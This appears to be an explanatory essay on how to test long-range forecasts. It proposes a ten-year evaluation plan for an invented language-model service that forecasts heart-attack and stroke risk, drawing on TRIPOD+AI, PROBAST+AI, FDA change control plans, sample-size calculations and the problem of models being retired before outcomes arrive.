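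Real forecasts over decades are rare. Open Philanthropy notes that many old ones are too vague to score, and that the statistics needed to check a forecast may no longer exist when it comes due. An exception is a set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which experts and well-informed generalists estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them after 25 years in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

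Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in the short-range forecasts. This suggests that skill at forecasting five years ahead gives some indication of skill at 25 years, at least on the same topic. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics that change slowly, and they acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for the forecasters to think.

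The study also describes a common mistake in long-range forecasts, which is to misjudge how risk builds up. If the chance of an event is f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% yearly risk becomes about 63% over a century. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Researchers could ask a language model for both yearly and ten-year risks and look for the same mistakes, as long as they allow for risks that rise with age.

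Heart attacks should be easier to forecast than world events because a model can learn from millions of similar people, whereas events such as a country's decision to build nuclear weapons have few precedents. But forecasting health also requires predicting changes in treatment and habits that affect nearly everyone at once, which is more like forecasting world events.

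## A ten-year test plan for AI forecasts and advice

A developer who launches a ten-year forecast in December 2026 can't fully test it until December 2036, but can decide now how to test it. This section proposes a test plan. Most of its steps follow an existing standard or practice, though no standard requires all of them.

The example is an invented service that opens in December 2026. Users aged 40 to 69 enter facts about their health, and a language model gives each user a ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke. The average risk is 5%. One user is the woman who reads that her risk is 12%.

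### What existing standards require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they build or test a prediction model for healthcare. The checklist covers reporting, not the quality of the study. For example, a study with no protocol can still comply if the researchers state that they didn't prepare one.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions for judging how well developers built a model and 18 for judging how well researchers tested it. It keeps the two sets separate because the trustworthiness of test results depends on how carefully researchers ran the test, whether the model is good or bad.

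In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes an alternative for AI, in which the manufacturer submits a plan listing the changes it intends to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, isn't binding.

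| | Calibration | Time | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Name the performance measures, such as calibration, and give results with confidence intervals | Give the dates of recruitment, the end of follow-up and the horizon | Describe any recalibration and report how the updated model performs |
| PROBAST+AI | Judge whether the researchers measured performance properly, for example by checking calibration | Judge whether the gap between predictors and outcome is appropriate | Judge an update, such as adding a predictor, as the development of a model |
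| FDA change plans | Fix the performance measures and pass marks in advance | Monitor the device after release | Test each new version against both the original and the previous version |

None of the three sets a pass mark for calibration or a limit on how old a test result can be. The FDA guidance also cites a rule requiring manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of a device, and for at least two years after its release. If a manufacturer counted each model version as a separate device with a one-year life, it could discard the records in December 2028, eight years before the outcomes are complete. A forecasting service would therefore need its own rule with a longer retention period.

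American regulation may not cover the invented service. In January 2026 the FDA eased its enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the agency had authorized any device that uses generative AI. Most manufacturers of AI devices already on sale didn't use change plans between 2023 and 2025, as RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports.

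The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), one question is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it well afterwards. That might be reasonable for software that reads X-rays, since doctors can often find its mistakes within weeks, but users of a ten-year forecast would face the extra uncertainty for most of a decade.

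### Before the first forecast

The service can do the following before it opens, except for the storage in steps 3 and 4, which continues with every new user.

1. Define the outcome, the horizon and the treatment assumption. The service predicts a first heart attack or stroke that appears in hospital or death records within ten years of the forecast, under usual care. Usual care includes any statins that people start later. TRIPOD+AI covers all three points.
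2. Record the whole forecasting system: the exact model version, the prompt, settings such as temperature, any search results the model receives, and the code that turns its answers into a percentage. Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI likewise report how they calculated a model's predictions.
3. Store every forecast on the day the service makes it, with the date, the user's inputs and the risk for each year. The woman's entry might show 1% after one year, 5% after five and 12% after ten. If the service averages several answers from the model, it should keep them all.
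4. Store a simple baseline for the same person on the same day. This could be her risk from age and sex alone, together with her risk under PREVENT. Moons and colleagues also recommend naming a comparison model at the outset. Calculating the baseline in 2036 would be riskier, because the established scores may have changed by then.
5. Fix the dates of the checks and the results that would end the claim. Manufacturers do something similar under the FDA guidance, which has them record any change that fails its test and not release it.
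6. Register the plan with an outside body, and send that body a hash of the stored forecasts each month. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. In 2036, outsiders could use it to confirm that nobody had altered the forecasts.

Step 5 has to allow for repeated checks, because each one is another chance for a sound forecaster to fail by bad luck. Four independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Checks on the same people overlap, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. To correct for this, Foo and Chang fix the schedule in advance and widen every margin of error. For a single result checked four times, the margin becomes 2.50 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

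### How many people, and when to check

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 events, which gives a rough minimum. At a ten-year risk of 5%, the service would have to follow 2,000 to 4,000 people for the full ten years. A check after one year, when the risk is about 0.5%, would need 20,000 to 40,000 people.

People will also drop out. If 5% of those remaining leave each year, 40% will have gone after ten years. To end up with 2,000 to 4,000 complete histories, the service would have to start with about 3,300 to 6,700 people. Fewer people would be enough if the test also counted partial histories, since someone who leaves after eight years still provides eight years of evidence. The service could then expect to observe 100 to 200 events by starting with about 2,600 to 5,100 people.

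These numbers apply to one overall result. A group that makes up a tenth of the users would need 100 events of its own, which raises the ten-year minimum to 20,000 people even if nobody drops out. Artificial records can't make up for a shortage of events because, as Foo and Chang explain, records generated from existing data add no new information about risk.

The service recruits 40,000 users who agree to ten years of follow-up. It calculates a forecast for each of them but shows it to only a randomly chosen half. The other 20,000 still get usual care, including an ordinary risk score from their doctor, and their outcomes test the forecasts under those conditions. An ethics committee would have to approve this, and would probably want a rule for cases where the hidden forecast is far higher than the doctor's score.

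The table gives the schedule for those 20,000 people. It assumes that the predicted risk is constant from year to year and that 5% of the remaining people leave each year. The expected events count each person's risk only while the service can follow that person. The service will stop claiming good calibration if the whole margin of error for the O:E ratio lies below 0.8 or above 1.25. These limits are the invented service's own choice.

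| Check | People not lost | Expected events | O:E ratio that ends the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 19,000 | 100 | Below about 0.57 or above about 1.53 |
| December 2028 | 18,000 | 194 | Below about 0.64 or above about 1.45 |
| December 2031 | 15,500 | 447 | Below about 0.69 or above about 1.38 |
| December 2036 | 12,000 | 784 | Below about 0.72 or above about 1.35 |

Suppose the service predicts 50% too many events throughout, so the true ratio is 0.67. It would have about a 13% chance of failing the first check, 34% the second, 77% the third and 97% the last. A pass in 2027 is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. A failure in 2027 also needs careful interpretation, because undiagnosed illness can produce extra events in the first year. The service should therefore also report the second year separately.

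At every check, the service should compare its Brier score with those of the stored baselines. If its forecasts are no better than the baseline that uses only age and sex, it should stop claiming that the AI adds anything, even if the forecasts are well calibrated.

It should also check calibration near the 10% threshold for statins, since most users will be far below it. In Foo and Chang's study of infant deaths, the evidence met a standard based on the whole population too early, when the right decision was still unclear for more than half of the kinds of baby that might need referral. If a tenth of the 20,000 people have a predicted risk of about 10%, then before allowing for dropout, roughly 200 of them should have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, which is enough for a separate check.

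With 20,000 people in each half and no dropout, a ten-year comparison between the halves would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 5% to 4.4%. If people dropped out, the fall would have to be larger to have the same chance of being detected.

### When the model disappears before the outcomes arrive

Medicine has rarely faced this problem. QRISK3 dates from 2017, and anyone can still calculate a score from its published formula. AI developers, however, often replace their models within months. A service that switched models every three months would use about 40 in the ten years to December 2036.

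A service that rents its model from another company may not control when it switches, because that company can update or withdraw the model. The FDA is considering how to handle such updates, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

One answer is to preserve the old model and run it again later. In 2036, researchers could run a model frozen in December 2026 on records from 2026 in any country and compare its forecasts with ten years of outcomes. The model can't have learned what happened after it was frozen, so as long as it had no access to search, the test would avoid the leakage that spoils most backtests of language models. Researchers could also find out why the model failed by altering one fact in a record and seeing how the forecast changes.

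Preserving the model depends on the company that owns it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But a company can close within ten years, and keeping the weights doesn't guarantee that outside researchers can run them. The service would also need to keep its prompt, its code and suitable computers. Even then, the result would describe a model that patients had stopped using years earlier.

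Researchers can also test a fixed procedure instead of each model, as Jenkins and colleagues propose for scores that developers update often. The procedure might be to take the supplier's newest model, give it the same prompt, recalibrate its forecasts on the latest two years of outcomes, and release it only if it passes a set of tests. Researchers then score each forecast once its outcome is known, whichever version made it. Jenkins and colleagues call this prequential testing and note that economic forecasters already use it.

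Pooling data across model versions provides more events to analyze. If each of 40 versions served 1,000 participants with a 5% ten-year risk, there would be only about 50 events per version, too few to judge it alone, but about 2,000 in total. However, the fortieth version may work quite differently from the first, and a good average could hide a bad version. Developers of ordinary risk scores can also test an updating procedure on old records, but a new language model's training data may already include what happened in those years. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still don't know how best to validate models that keep changing.

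The service can reduce this weakness by running the old and new models on the same people each time it switches, much as the FDA guidance recommends. Evidence about the old model's overall calibration remains useful if the average predicted risk goes from 5.0% to 5.1%, which raises the expected number of events by only 2%, but not if it goes to 7%. Similar averages aren't enough, because the new model could still give individuals very different risks.

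The simplest option is to judge only the stored forecasts. Researchers need just the numbers, the dates and the outcomes, so this works even if the supplier has deleted the model. It also tests the forecasts that people actually received. But researchers can't learn how the model would have done with other people or different wording, and they may not be able to explain a failure.

A service should at least store its forecasts, because nobody can honestly recreate them later. If it wants to make claims about its current model, it should also test its updating procedure. Old models are most worth preserving if they had many users, because their mistakes would have affected the most people.

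### Open-ended inputs and missing records

Medical risk scores use the same facts about every patient. Generative tools can accept open-ended inputs and give different outputs for similar prompts, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. One user might type "blood pressure 152 over 94" and another "blood pressure a bit high". PROBAST+AI includes a question about whether researchers measured the predictors in a similar way for everyone, and the answer for this service would be no.

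Participants could fill in a short standard form after typing their own account, and the service could make one forecast from each. If it forecasts 12% from a woman's form and 7% from her own words, the developer has found a problem without waiting for any outcome. The official test should still use the forecasts from people's own words, because that is what the service uses in practice.

Finding out what happened to users is harder. QRISK3 used records that general practices were already keeping on their patients, but an app has no such records. Its users live in different health systems and may delete their accounts within a month. At the start, the service needs permission to match each participant with hospital and death records for ten years, and a second way to contact anyone who moves.

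Those who agree may be healthier or more careful than those who refuse. The service can compare the ages and predicted risks of the two groups and reweight the results if they differ. It can't correct for traits it never recorded, such as how willing people are to see a doctor.

Long follow-up also creates a privacy risk, since the service would hold people's names alongside intimate health details for a decade. A separate organization could keep the names, do the matching and return only totals for sufficiently large groups, but this would make individual errors harder to investigate. It is also unclear who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should divide the work.

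### Testing advice

Free-text advice has no single outcome to check, so it is harder to score than a forecast. A man who follows a chatbot's advice to leave his job and retrain as an electrician might earn more but enjoy the work less. If researchers wait until the ten years are over to choose among income, health and happiness as the measure, they will probably find one that improved.

Researchers would test AI advice in a randomized trial. They would recruit people with the same kind of question, such as whether to change careers, and randomly offer half of them the AI service and the other half an existing source, such as a careers adviser. At the start, everyone would agree to let the researchers follow their tax or employment records for ten years. The researchers would name one main outcome in advance, perhaps income in the tenth year, and list the others as secondary. They would then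 compare everyone offered the AI service with everyone offered the existing source, whether or not they used it.

They should also classify each conversation within a few weeks, before anyone knows how things will turn out. Two people could record whether the AI recommended retraining, staying put or neither, which would help explain the final result.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in income of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group. Allowing for 40% dropout raises this to about 2,600. If only half of the people offered the service use it, and the rest gain nothing, the average effect is halved and the trial needs four times as many people, or about 10,500 in each group. Many people in the comparison group will consult other chatbots over the ten years, so the trial would measure what this service adds to the help people can already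 get, which is what a government or employer paying for it would want to know.

The service will change its model during the trial, as it would in ordinary use, so researchers should record which version each person used. They can describe the result as the effect of offering that service from 2026, but not as the effect of the model current in 2036.

### What a developer may claim

Fan and colleagues argue that stronger clinical claims need stronger evidence. They distinguish three abilities: predicting how a patient's illness will develop, comparing treatments, and planning care, so evidence for one doesn't establish another. The table uses invented results to show how the same idea applies to the wording of claims.

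| Evidence | A claim it would support | What it would not support |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test on old records | "Predicted and observed ten-year risks agreed in people from the same records whom we kept out of training." | The forecasts are accurate for people who join today. |
| Ten-year temporal test | "A model that we froze in 2016 predicted 10% more events than happened by 2026." | The next decade will bring similar changes. |
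| External tests at 15 sites | "The O:E ratio ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, and we expect between 0.7 and 1.4 at a new site." | A new site can skip its own test. |
| Check after two years | "We have found no error large enough to end our claim." | The ten-year risks are right. |
| Full follow-up | "Forecasts from December 2026 matched outcomes up to December 2036 among participants under usual care." | The current version is equally accurate. |
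| Randomized trial of advice | "People whom we offered the advice earned more after ten years, on average." | The advice will help a particular person. |

For a language model, the first three claims also require evidence that leakage didn't improve the results. Without that evidence, the developer should describe the test as a backtest with possible leakage.

The word "validated" is best avoided in all six cases, for the reasons Van Calster and colleagues give. A claim should also name the version tested. The FDA guidance similarly recommends that a device's labelling describe the version available to users and leave out changes the manufacturer hasn't yet made.

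If the invented service has run only a held-out test by December 2026, it could print this beside the woman's 12% forecast: "We tested this method on old records. We will know in 2036 how accurate forecasts like yours were."
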